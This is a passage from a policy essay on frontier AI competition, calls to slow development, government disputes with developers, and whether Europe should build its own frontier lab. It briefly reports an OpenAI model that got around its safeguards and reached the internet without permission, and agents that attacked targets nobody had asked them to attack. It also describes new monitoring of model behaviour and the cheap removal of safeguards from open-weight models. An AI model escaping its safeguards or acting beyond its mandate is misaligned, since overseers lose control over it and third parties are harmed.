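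The policy also covers decisions to proceed because rivals are already creating much of the danger, which Anthropic calls a marginal risk argument. If Anthropic relies partly on such an argument when the industry's overall risk is high, its regular risk report must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Such a report would be much better evidence than a general statement about competition, because it would link rivals to a particular decision.

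### OpenAI's accident

OpenAI tightened its safeguards in the summer of 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company found signs that its next major model, Astra, might have reached the highest level of cyber danger in its safety framework, and it paused work on the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites both the break-in and the signs about Astra.

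The same day, the company announced that it would rewrite the framework, most of which dated from December 2023. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI also paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. A new monitoring system checks everything OpenAI's most capable models produce during certain kinds of training, and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. It adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed.

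That is a substantial disadvantage for a company in close competition with Anthropic and Google, and OpenAI accepted it without waiting for them to do the same. The accident and the Astra tests explain the change much better than any rival's action. Competition might have contributed to the accident, since a company under less pressure might have checked more carefully. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it underestimated what the model could do, and nothing in his explanation shows that OpenAI was hurrying.

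On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the critical level and would need stronger safeguards. OpenAI released it on 3 September, two days after Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. The timing is poor evidence that the companies were racing, because OpenAI had already delayed the model and strengthened its protections, and a launch date that close to a rival's could easily be a coincidence.

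### The call to slow down

In July, more than a thousand people working at AI laboratories asked for a way to control the pace of development. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling for developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

Amodei's first reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which had made progress much faster since about the summer. His second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

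The essay also explains why Amodei did not support a pause in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act independently, so researchers could have learned little from the extra time. They now have plenty to study in current models, and Amodei thinks even another year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

The proposal has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. Anthropic committed to this at once.
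2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including on how to verify compliance.

The first step supports the others, since a company will be reluctant to slow down if it can't tell whether its rivals are slowing down too. Fudenberg and Koh see the same role for outside evaluators.

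*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal to slow the AI race. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. When Amodei made the proposal, Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf considers Amodei's essay a good argument for giving people like him less power over how fast AI is developed.

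### Who gains from a slower race

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen took up the call to slow down, but others in Europe, including Mistral and some French and German officials, dismissed it as self-serving or as irrelevant to companies that still had to catch up.

Whether a slower pace helps the leader depends on how the limit works. Suppose a developer is three months behind, meaning it needs three months at its normal speed to reach the leader's current level. If a rule makes both companies work at half speed, it needs six months. The rule alone has doubled the leader's lead in time, so a European company could reasonably call it self-serving.

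A limit that applies only to the most advanced models would shrink the leader's advantage, because the leader would have to wait while the company behind carried on. Mistral's models are well below the frontier, so such a limit would probably not affect them for some time. It would still matter to Europeans who use American models or could be harmed by an accident with one.

*Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) objects that Amodei's essay never mentions Europe, although the AI Act already requires much of what the essay recommends. The comparison is fair for testing and incident reporting. But the Act does not limit the speed of development and, as Hungary's proposal for European safety teams shows, gives outsiders no clear right to work inside a developer.

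Amodei may simply have been writing for an American audience, or trying to avoid the suspicion of European rules that Leicht describes.

### Safety cooperation and competition law

The second step could violate antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors because companies can use them to raise prices or keep others out. An agreement to release models less often would limit what customers can buy, even if the companies made it for safety reasons. Amodei therefore asked the US government to mediate between developers or to permit some discussions that the law might otherwise forbid.

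*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes another way of organising safety talks. There is good reason to be suspicious of a broad exemption, because the largest developers could use it to protect their positions and customers would find it hard to tell a delay for safety from one that kept prices high.

Some kinds of cooperation are easier to justify than others. If OpenAI tells Anthropic about a new way to bypass safeguards, both can fix the problem and still compete for customers. Shared testing methods also leave each company free to decide what it sells. Agreements on when to train or release a model are much closer to a cartel, but limiting the pace of progress would require them. A government could reduce the risk of collusion by setting the limit itself, so that competitors didn't have to negotiate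 it.

The EU has some influence over whether developers can coordinate releases, even without a frontier developer of its own. An American antitrust exemption would not protect companies from European competition law, which can apply to agreements made abroad if they affect the EU market. Developers that wanted to coordinate would therefore have a reason to consult the Commission. It could ask for safety conditions in return, such as publishing the evidence for each delay, or it could make useful cooperation harder by refusing to say what it would allow.

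### The White House accord

On 29 September, seventeen days after the essay, President Trump and six AI companies signed an agreement at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories and reports that the administration was considering making the terms legally binding.

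The accord supported outside scrutiny but not a slower pace. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as press ahead, show optimism and "police yourselves". The US government also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a small move towards Amodei's third step.

The companies and governments at the centre of the industry thus decided what the debate was about. Anthropic and OpenAI proposed the measures, the US government chose which of them to support, and China was the foreign country whose cooperation mattered most. European leaders mainly responded to others' proposals. The EU had written many of the relevant rules years earlier, but there is no sign that they led Anthropic to accept outside evaluators in September.

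Europe might have done better if the Commission, Mistral and the larger member states had agreed on the kind of limit they wanted. They could then have offered a ready-made rule while the American companies were asking for one. Agreement was difficult because their interests differed. A government that hopes to have its own frontier developer has less reason to support a limit that might later bind that developer.

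### Competing to be safer

Competition can also lead companies to improve their safeguards, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this works in hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

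Amodei has an obvious interest in this account because it justifies Anthropic's decision to build frontier models. He admits in the essay that the account also has a problem, since the effect is stronger for a leading company but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

The spread of safety frameworks is some evidence that Anthropic influenced other developers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, and by early 2026 eleven companies had followed Anthropic. Some also adopted filters to block requests for help with biological weapons. But governments were also asking for frameworks, most visibly at the Seoul summit, so the early adoptions by OpenAI and Google DeepMind are better evidence of Anthropic's influence than the later ones.

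Commitments to outside evaluators followed a similar pattern. Anthropic made one in September, and on 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI may have wanted to match its rival, but it had also suffered the accident that prompted much of the debate, and the White House accord had recommended similar measures after Anthropic made its commitment. The timing is therefore at most moderate evidence that competition improved safety.

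The November essay also announced that Anthropic was moving the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. No accident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay was at least six weeks and was meant to improve security and alignment, and that the company was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety-related projects.

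Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes this as a first small step towards a speed limit. OpenAI had delayed the training of its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Both companies acknowledged that slowing down could help their competitors gain on them.

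These decisions are evidence against the simplest account of the race, in which no company dares to slow down first. They are harder to reconcile with Anthropic's argument in February that it could not commit to acting alone. But a company that chooses to wait six weeks can change its mind if a rival catches up, whereas the old promise could have required it to wait indefinitely. Anthropic was also in the lead, by Karpf's account, so a delay was less risky for it than for a company in third place.

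*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the six-week delay. Investors may have trusted the company more for being careful, or thought that six weeks made little difference. A single rise in the share price isn't enough to tell which, and a longer delay might have lowered the price.

Anthropic is also working on rules for other developers. In its October roadmap, it promised a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The November essay proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits, and Amodei wants any federal law to leave American states free to go further in most areas. These efforts partly answer an objection from Williams and Freund, who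 argued in the spring that a company worried about collective action problems should do more to support regulation.

### How to separate competition from other causes

Public frameworks are a limited source because companies write them for outsiders. Records of how long each test lasted would be more useful. If developers regularly gave evaluators less time when a rival was about to release a model, that would be strong evidence of a race to the bottom. Researchers would need to compare similarly dangerous models and account for the possibility that a company may shorten its tests because it has become better at them.

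Researchers could also study moments when a competitor suddenly lost ground for unrelated reasons. The American export-control order took Anthropic's two newest models off the market for nearly three weeks in June 2026. If pressure from Anthropic had been making OpenAI and Google hurry, they might have used the time to test more thoroughly. But three weeks is short compared with the time it takes to develop a model, and OpenAI soon faced restrictions of its own. Anthropic's delay until January is a better case to study because its rivals know about it in advance and could use the extra weeks for safety work or to catch up.

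The AI Office can demand documents that could include some of the necessary records, such as test schedules and the reasons for changing them. Its staff could then compare several companies to see whether tests became shorter as rivals' launches approached. They would have to keep most of the details confidential, but they could publish the overall pattern, which no single developer can see.

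## Whether a region should build its own frontier developer

When the debate about slowing AI development began in September 2026, the companies whose agreement mattered most were American. No European developer was advanced enough for its consent to make much difference. Supporters of a European frontier developer hope it would give the region something to offer in such talks. They also want models that the US government can't switch off, staff who know how they are made, and a company that European governments could license or restrain.

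*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), an essay written during the June cut-off, sets out the case for building one. If the best AI systems bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and the United States is too unpredictable to share them reliably, a country needs its own frontier system at almost any price. Leicht is unsure about both premises and expects that no government will pay for such a system, but thinks sceptics, including Leicht, dismissed the idea too quickly.

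The argument that a region should build its own frontier developer to secure its access to AI is mainly about prosperity and defence. A hospital that keeps its AI system during a diplomatic dispute is better off, but that alone doesn't make any developer test its models more carefully.

### What ownership would add to influence

**Assured access** to a domestic model would help users more than testers, because owning one model doesn't give a government the right to inspect other companies' models. However, testers with unlimited access to an equally capable model could learn what to expect from the others.

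A region's own model would have to be close to the frontier for this to work. Leicht argues that a "fast follower", a company that stays a few months behind the leaders, solves the wrong problem. If the United States restricts access to its best models, the follower can't see what to copy, and having the second-best model gives little protection. If the United States keeps access open, importing its models is cheaper than building them.

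That seems too strict, because access can also fail briefly or for only some users. A slightly older domestic model could keep public services running until a dispute ended. Leicht accepts that followers have some uses, including secure access where the newest capabilities don't matter, and would support them through ordinary economic policy.

**Expertise** is easier for a region to get without owning a developer. AISI hired people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although DeepMind's existing presence in London probably helped. *AI Preparedness*, a set of policy proposals from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, lists hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay among its six most urgent measures. It treats a joint European institution for training models as a longer-term project.

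A new developer could make the AI Office's hiring problem worse for the first few years, because the two would compete for the same people. Leicht's plan would pay about 150 senior researchers $5–8 million a year each, which the AI Office could never match. Some of those researchers might later move into government.

The best safety argument for a region building its own frontier developer is that the region would have legal authority over the company. A host government can regulate how a company trains its models and how it uses the ones it never sells, which is where the EU's market rules are weakest. It can also enforce its rules without threatening to close its market.

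But this authority would cover only the new developer. A European licence could stop a European company from releasing a dangerous model, but that danger would not exist if Europe had never built the company. To make OpenAI's or Alibaba's models safer, the European developer would have to take customers from them, show that stricter practices were affordable, or give its government something to offer in negotiations.

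Having its own frontier developer might help a region most in **bargaining**. The region could offer to slow the developer down if others did the same with theirs, or to open it to foreign inspectors in exchange for access to developers elsewhere. Other regions would have little reason to accept while the developer was far behind. By the time they had more reason, the developer might have made the race more dangerous, as Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests.

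### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The United States has the kind of authority over developers that Europe lacks. In June 2026, it used this authority to get stronger safeguards on Fable 5. Earlier that year, it had used its power as a customer to demand fewer restrictions.

Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. According to Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the company wanted assurances on both, but the government rejected any restrictions. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. Both men announced these decisions on social media without citing any legal authority (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026, *Anthropic Designated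 a “Supply Chain Risk”*, a law firm's note to clients).

The measures went well beyond cancelling a contract. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military. The court called the official record justifying these actions "slim". On 27 August it set aside the designation, finding that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing its public comments about safe uses of Claude.

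On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on a parallel designation under a 2018 law on supply-chain security, upholding the label by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority pointed to restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation already under way.

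The judges found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

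The Pentagon's position has reasonable defenders. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier of essential AI creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Tsiphorah Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, thinks the dispute is less about ethics than about who controls national security capabilities that private companies develop. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide such questions.

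Even so, a limit on autonomous weapons is a safety norm, and the government punished Anthropic for keeping it. The punishment is weak evidence that the government can influence Anthropic, because the company refused to change its terms and went to court. Other developers that want government contracts may have concluded that keeping such limits could put those contracts at risk.

A European government could face the same temptation. In Leicht's plan, the new developer's main customers at first would be the participating governments and private users that need high security. The AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military purposes, so a defence ministry could press for fewer safeguards on such systems without breaking the Act. Several governments sharing control might restrain each other, and courts could limit them, as the Californian court did. But ownership would give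 safety officials more power only if they persuaded their own governments.

### Mistral and the will to regulate

A home developer can also influence its government. In November 2023, during the final negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties. Mistral, then less than a year old, had argued that the EU should regulate products rather than the underlying models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and held shares in it, campaigned against strict rules.

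The campaign only partly succeeded. The final Act kept its duties for GPAI models but reduced them for open-source models that pose no systemic risk. This suited Mistral, which released many of its models openly. A few months later, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, and some members of the European Parliament asked whether the supposedly European campaign had also served American interests.

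Mistral's later record is mixed. In July 2025 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined other European business leaders in asking for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations, but the company signed the Code of Practice. In September 2026 it was among the European critics of the call to slow frontier development.

Mistral's influence is hard to separate from the French and German governments' general worry about European competitiveness, and they might have opposed the rules anyway. Still, the episode is a warning, because Mistral was a small start-up, and a government would find it much harder to resist its own frontier developer. If treasuries had put hundreds of billions into that developer, a delay for safety would also postpone the return on public money.

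Ownership need not have this effect. Anthropic has supported binding rules on frontier developers in the United States, and a publicly owned company might do the same if its founding agreement required it. The EU could also leave enforcement with an authority that has no stake in the company. These arrangements would be easier to settle before investing than after the developer has become important to several national economies.

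### What a frontier developer would cost

Leicht estimates that a group of democracies would need about $500 billion over four years. The essay gives these components:

| Item | Leicht's estimate, $ billion |
|---|---:|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, with data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments and subsidies to keep public support | 80 |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up | 65 |
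| Buying European and Canadian AI companies | 25 |
| Renting computing power before the data centres open | 25 |
| Energy and improvements to the grid | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI agents for programming | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

Leicht claims only to have the right order of magnitude. The second-largest item covers cheaper electricity for industry, payments to regions that host data centres, and support for people the project harms. Leicht says this is effectively "a package of bribes", but compares it with what governments spent to protect their economies from Covid and high energy prices.

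The budget has no separate item for safety. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the training it covers. If half of the project's computing needed similar monitoring, the cost would rise by nearly $30 billion. A project meant to set an example on safety would probably also take longer.

The EU currently plans to spend far less. On 30 July 2026 the Commission opened a tender for up to seven "gigafactories", large computing centres for AI, with up to €10 billion in public money. Brookings reports that about half of this would come from the EU budget and that the Commission hopes to attract at least €20 billion more from private investors. At the exchange rate Brookings uses, the public part is about $12 billion, or 2 per cent of Leicht's total. Adding the private money would raise the share to 7 per cent. The first centres should open around mid-2028.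 They would provide the computing power to train models, but it is still unclear who would train them.

Five American companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) expect to spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI. That is an average of $140 billion each. Leicht's project would cost a coalition of states about $125 billion a year, slightly less than the average for one of these companies. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the companies also need computing power to serve billions of customers.

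Speed could matter as much as money. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. If delays cost the same per megawatt in Europe, a year spent waiting for permits and grid connections would cost Leicht's proposed 5–6 gigawatt project $25–30 billion.

In a June interview with the podcast host Tom Reed, Leicht expected the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months that governments delay, bringing it closer to $600 billion by December. Leicht thought the rich democracies could afford the project, but that no treasury would agree to it. The project has no clear customers, and American pressure or a change of mood among voters could stop it.

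Choosing the members would be difficult. Leicht considers the EU, Canada and Australia the most likely core, because Britain, Japan and South Korea depend heavily on the United States for their security. The United States could encourage any member to leave by offering it data centres or better access to American models. To prevent departures, members would have to commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start, with no way to withdraw them.

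The coalition would have to keep spending after it reached the frontier. Leicht expects a finished model to stay competitive for about three months. American companies pay for the next model with income from the last one, but the coalition would begin with few customers and might have to push its own firms to buy from it. If its model was worse than rival models, this would hurt those firms.

guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, a reply to Leicht, worries that such an honest price could become a case for doing nothing. This is a fair concern if the aim is a stronger European AI industry, since smaller investments can help with that. It is less persuasive if the aim is a frontier developer, because a tenth of the money would probably buy another company below the frontier.

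### Dependence on American chips

Even a fully funded developer would need processors designed in the United States. Japan's Noetra project, for example, has investment from 44 companies and organisations. It will train models for robots and industrial machines, using Japanese engineering and factory data that few competitors can match. But its planned computing cluster will contain about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin processors, so Brookings considers it exposed to American jurisdiction.

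Noetra's cluster is also small by frontier standards. It has less than 1 per cent as many chips as Leicht's plan, although its Rubin processors are newer. Noetra is not trying to match Claude or GPT, and its most ambitious robotics model is due around 2030. Noetra could give Japan a strong position in industrial AI without making the country a host of frontier developers.

American control over chips can extend to their remote use. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies need licences for their advanced AI chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*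 (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

The rule targets China, and a European developer using a European data centre for its own work would not need a licence. But Washington now restricts the use of chips in one country based on which company in another country rents them, and it could write a similar rule against a project it considered a threat.

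Dependence on chips is still less immediate than dependence on a foreign model. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone at once, whereas a processor already installed in Finland would keep working after an export ban. A regional developer could keep serving its existing model while it struggled to train the next one. Brookings suggests stockpiling chips, supporting Japanese and South Korean manufacturers, and training smaller models more efficiently, but it does not expect these measures to close the gap in computing power.

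Leicht proposes protecting the project by threatening to withhold ASML's machines, raw materials and perhaps memory chips if the United States stopped selling it processors. This is more credible than using the same threat to demand safety tests, because the United States would only have to let Nvidia keep making profitable sales. Nvidia also relies on those supplies and would have reason to lobby for the project.

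But the threat would use up much of Europe's bargaining power. A government that had used ASML as leverage to secure three million chips could hardly use it again to ask for stricter testing at OpenAI. The region might therefore have less influence over safety than before until the new developer succeeded.

### Whether a late entrant can catch up

A newcomer can reach the frontier only if it improves faster than the leaders. It can copy methods that others have already tested and hire people who know them, which helps it catch up. Leicht thinks a well-funded project could deploy a frontier model about two years after the project starts. But hiring may become less useful as developers divide knowledge among their staff, and AI agents already do much of the work.

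The most serious difficulty for a new developer is that the leading developers use their newest models to write code and run experiments before anyone else can buy them. A new developer would start with no such model, and Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for frontier AI development. Leicht's plan sets aside $3 billion to buy access to agents from American companies until the project has its own, but those companies or their government could refuse.

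Evidence on how much AI speeds up the leaders' research is mixed. METR, which had access to internal data, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

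By contrast, Google DeepMind said in October that it had seen no significant acceleration in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to guide or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Google attributed the unusually strong results of one new model to more computing power and investment.

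Both accounts could be right, because the companies may use AI differently and the measures differ. METR looked at well-specified tasks, which AI handles best, while Google used its own broad index of capability. METR's finding has the advantage of coming from an outsider with internal data, but it covers only one company. Google's position may also have changed. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), published in late November, reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in recent gains.

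Whether the leaders speed up matters a great deal to a newcomer. Suppose the newcomer starts one year behind, measured at the leaders' old rate of progress, and wants to catch up in two years. If the leaders keep to the old rate, they make two years' progress in that time and the newcomer must make three, so it needs 1.5 times the old rate. If the leaders double their rate, they make four years' progress and the newcomer must make five, so it needs 2.5 times the old rate. In that case, a newcomer that kept to the old rate would end up three years behind.

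Leicht concludes that a country must either make a full attempt to build its own frontier developer or rely on others, because a permanent follower would never have agents good enough to keep up. METR's finding supports that reasoning but also implies that a full attempt is less likely to succeed. If Google's October account is more accurate, countries have more time to decide.

### Adoption, specialisation and alignment

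Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht adds that a country should not assume that good AI will always be available, but should not conclude that it has to build its own either. In the interview with Reed, Leicht preferred that allies supply what the American industry needs, including data centres and advanced manufacturing, in return for access.

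Using AI widely would have mixed effects on a region's influence over safety. The region would be a more valuable market and would learn more about how models fail in practice. The Centre for Future Generations similarly argues that Europe's power to export its rules depends on the size of its economy. But relying on American models would make it harder for the region to ban them.

The strategy assumes that access continues. Contracts with several developers would reduce the risk of losing access because of one company, but not because of an American order that applied to all of them. *Against Comparative Advantage* also warns that foreign firms with frontier AI could beat established companies in markets where a small lead grows quickly. If that is right, skilful adoption of second-best models would not be enough.

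*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a Chatham House research paper, recommends four approaches. A country can specialise in part of the AI supply chain, align with one superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several places.

Chatham House describes alignment as committing fully to one superpower's AI in exchange for guaranteed access, preferential treatment and lower costs. Britain's experience in June and September 2026 suggests that the guarantee of access would be weak.

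Specialisation looks more promising for safety, particularly if evaluation counts as a speciality. AISI's £100 million in public money is thousands of times less than Leicht's project would cost. A European institute as good as AISI could find faults in several companies' models, though only while it had access to them.

### Pooled projects

Some researchers think middle powers could train advanced models together for much less than Leicht expects. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, published on OECD.AI, the OECD's site on AI policy, compares training a model to writing a book, and running the model to printing copies. Countries could share the high cost of training and each run the model on their own computers. The article cites the European physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents.

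The article acknowledges that American firms control nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and Europe 5 per cent. But it also reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the available talent, because someone who grew up in France and works for OpenAI in San Francisco counts towards the 87.

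The article and Leicht disagree mainly about the cost of a frontier model. The article puts the cost of training leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars, rising to several billion within a few years, which is well within reach of a group of governments. Leicht considers such figures misleading because they leave out failed experiments, later stages of training and the AI agents that help with research. Including these gives a better estimate of the cost of building a company that stays at the frontier, while the article's figure is closer to the cost of training one model.

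A pooled project might not need to stay at the frontier. The article suggests concentrating on reliability and on models that governments can audit, which may matter more to members than matching frontier models on every benchmark. Such a project could develop safety methods that frontier developers then adopt. But it would do little to assure governments access to the most capable systems, and researchers working on weaker models might miss dangers that appear only in stronger ones.

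Brookings draws a lesson for a pooled AI project from Airbus and Gaia-X, an attempt to create a shared European cloud. Airbus had its own balance sheet, responsibility for a product and customers with binding orders. Gaia-X had a standards association and little capital, and never produced a competitor to the American companies. A pooled AI project would also need someone with the authority to delay a model for safety reasons, because a delay would be difficult if every member had to agree to it.

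### Attracting an existing developer

Austria proposed a shortcut during the June cut-off, when its state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wrote to the Commission suggesting "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union" (Reuters, *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*). Pröll offered legal certainty, market access, capital and shared values, but did not explain how the move would work. The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) notes that the letter could mean anything from a subsidiary to an equity stake, and that the Commission had not publicly replied by 29 June.

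Anthropic is very unlikely to move fully to Europe. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, an essay from the start of the Pentagon dispute, Leicht identifies computing power as the first obstacle. Anthropic alone had about a million Amazon chips coming into service, while the EU's public supercomputers had roughly 57,000 AI processors in total. The company was also preparing to sell shares in New York, where it could raise far more money than in Europe. Leicht warned that a public invitation would only help the administration portray Anthropic as disloyal.

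Washington could also stop the company from leaving. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* explains that the president could use export controls to keep the chips in the country, and emergency economic powers to freeze money and block the transfer of model parameters. Neither would need approval from Congress. A developer that abandoned its American assets would still have trouble buying chips abroad, because the government could pressure the manufacturers. The Recursive similarly says of Europe's offer that a company can move its headquarters and still depend on American chips and cloud services.

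Leicht therefore recommends persuading American developers to place a sizeable minority of their computing power and business in allied countries. If a developer broke a promise of access, the host could stop it from using the local data centre for anything else. The host could also tax some of the developer's profits.

A partial presence could help with safety too. The AI Act's reference to a company's "own use in the Union" would apply much more clearly to a developer that ran its internal models in Europe. The AI Office might then be able to examine systems the company never sold, without Europe having to build a competitor.

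Attracting developers could mean weaker rules in other areas. Leicht would offer them exemptions from copyright and data-protection law, faster permits and lower taxes, and several European countries would probably bid against each other. The Commission could limit this by negotiating for the whole EU, refusing to negotiate over the AI Act's safety duties, and asking for tests of internal models in return for the permits.

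## Open-weight models and distributed development

A region that cannot build or attract a frontier developer can still download a capable model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service or an approved partner. Some people welcome this because it limits the power of a few companies and two governments. Others fear it makes dangerous capabilities available to everyone within months.

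The debate is often about "distributed" development, a word that covers several arrangements with different effects on safety.

| What is distributed | How it could make AI safer | How it could make AI more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Development, among many independent companies | No single company or government controls the technology | Authorities have more developers to monitor |
| Possession, through open-weight models | Outside researchers can inspect the models, and no foreign government can switch off a downloaded copy | Users can remove the safeguards, nobody can recall the copies, and rivals catch up faster |
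| Ownership of one project, among several states | Members oversee the work together | The project may add another competitor to the race |

### Many independent developers

When the American order took Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, its users could switch to another company's model. Most of the obvious replacements were also American, so a wider order could have removed them too. Users would be better protected if the developers were spread across several countries. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) also opposes concentration on political grounds, arguing that the pursuit of large autonomous systems tends to give an "engineering elite" too much power over decisions that affect everyone.

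But more developers also means more chances for one of them to make a serious mistake. If each has a 5 per cent chance of releasing a dangerous model in a given year, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 23 per cent with five developers and 64 per cent with twenty. (The 5 per cent is invented.)

The effect of having many developers depends on the kind of harm. A model that gives bad medical advice does damage roughly in proportion to its number of users. If twenty developers share the market equally, each developer's mistakes reach only a twentieth of the users. The total expected damage is the same as with one developer, but a single fault is much less likely to affect everyone. However, someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs only one model that will help, however few customers it has. Having many developers therefore protects well against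 shared faults and abuse of power, but makes rare, catastrophic misuse more likely.

### What open weights allow

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, lists several benefits of open-weight models. Users can run a model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their work, and rely on it because no supplier can change or withdraw it. Some safety research, including work by AISI's transparency team, also requires access to the weights.

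Open-weight models are especially useful to governments that have trouble getting access to closed models. An evaluator in Nairobi can download the same weights as one in London and test them without anyone's permission. The findings may also apply to closed models of similar design, but evaluators can't use them to judge how well a closed model's filters and monitoring work.

The same freedom removes most of the developer's control. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its filters or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it permanently loses these options for every copy others have downloaded. It can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often undo that training. Removing safeguards costs a few thousand dollars of computing power, according to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee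 (2026) and the US House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The European Commission can order a recall, but this would also achieve little because the developer cannot collect the copies.

### Safeguards in recent open-weight models

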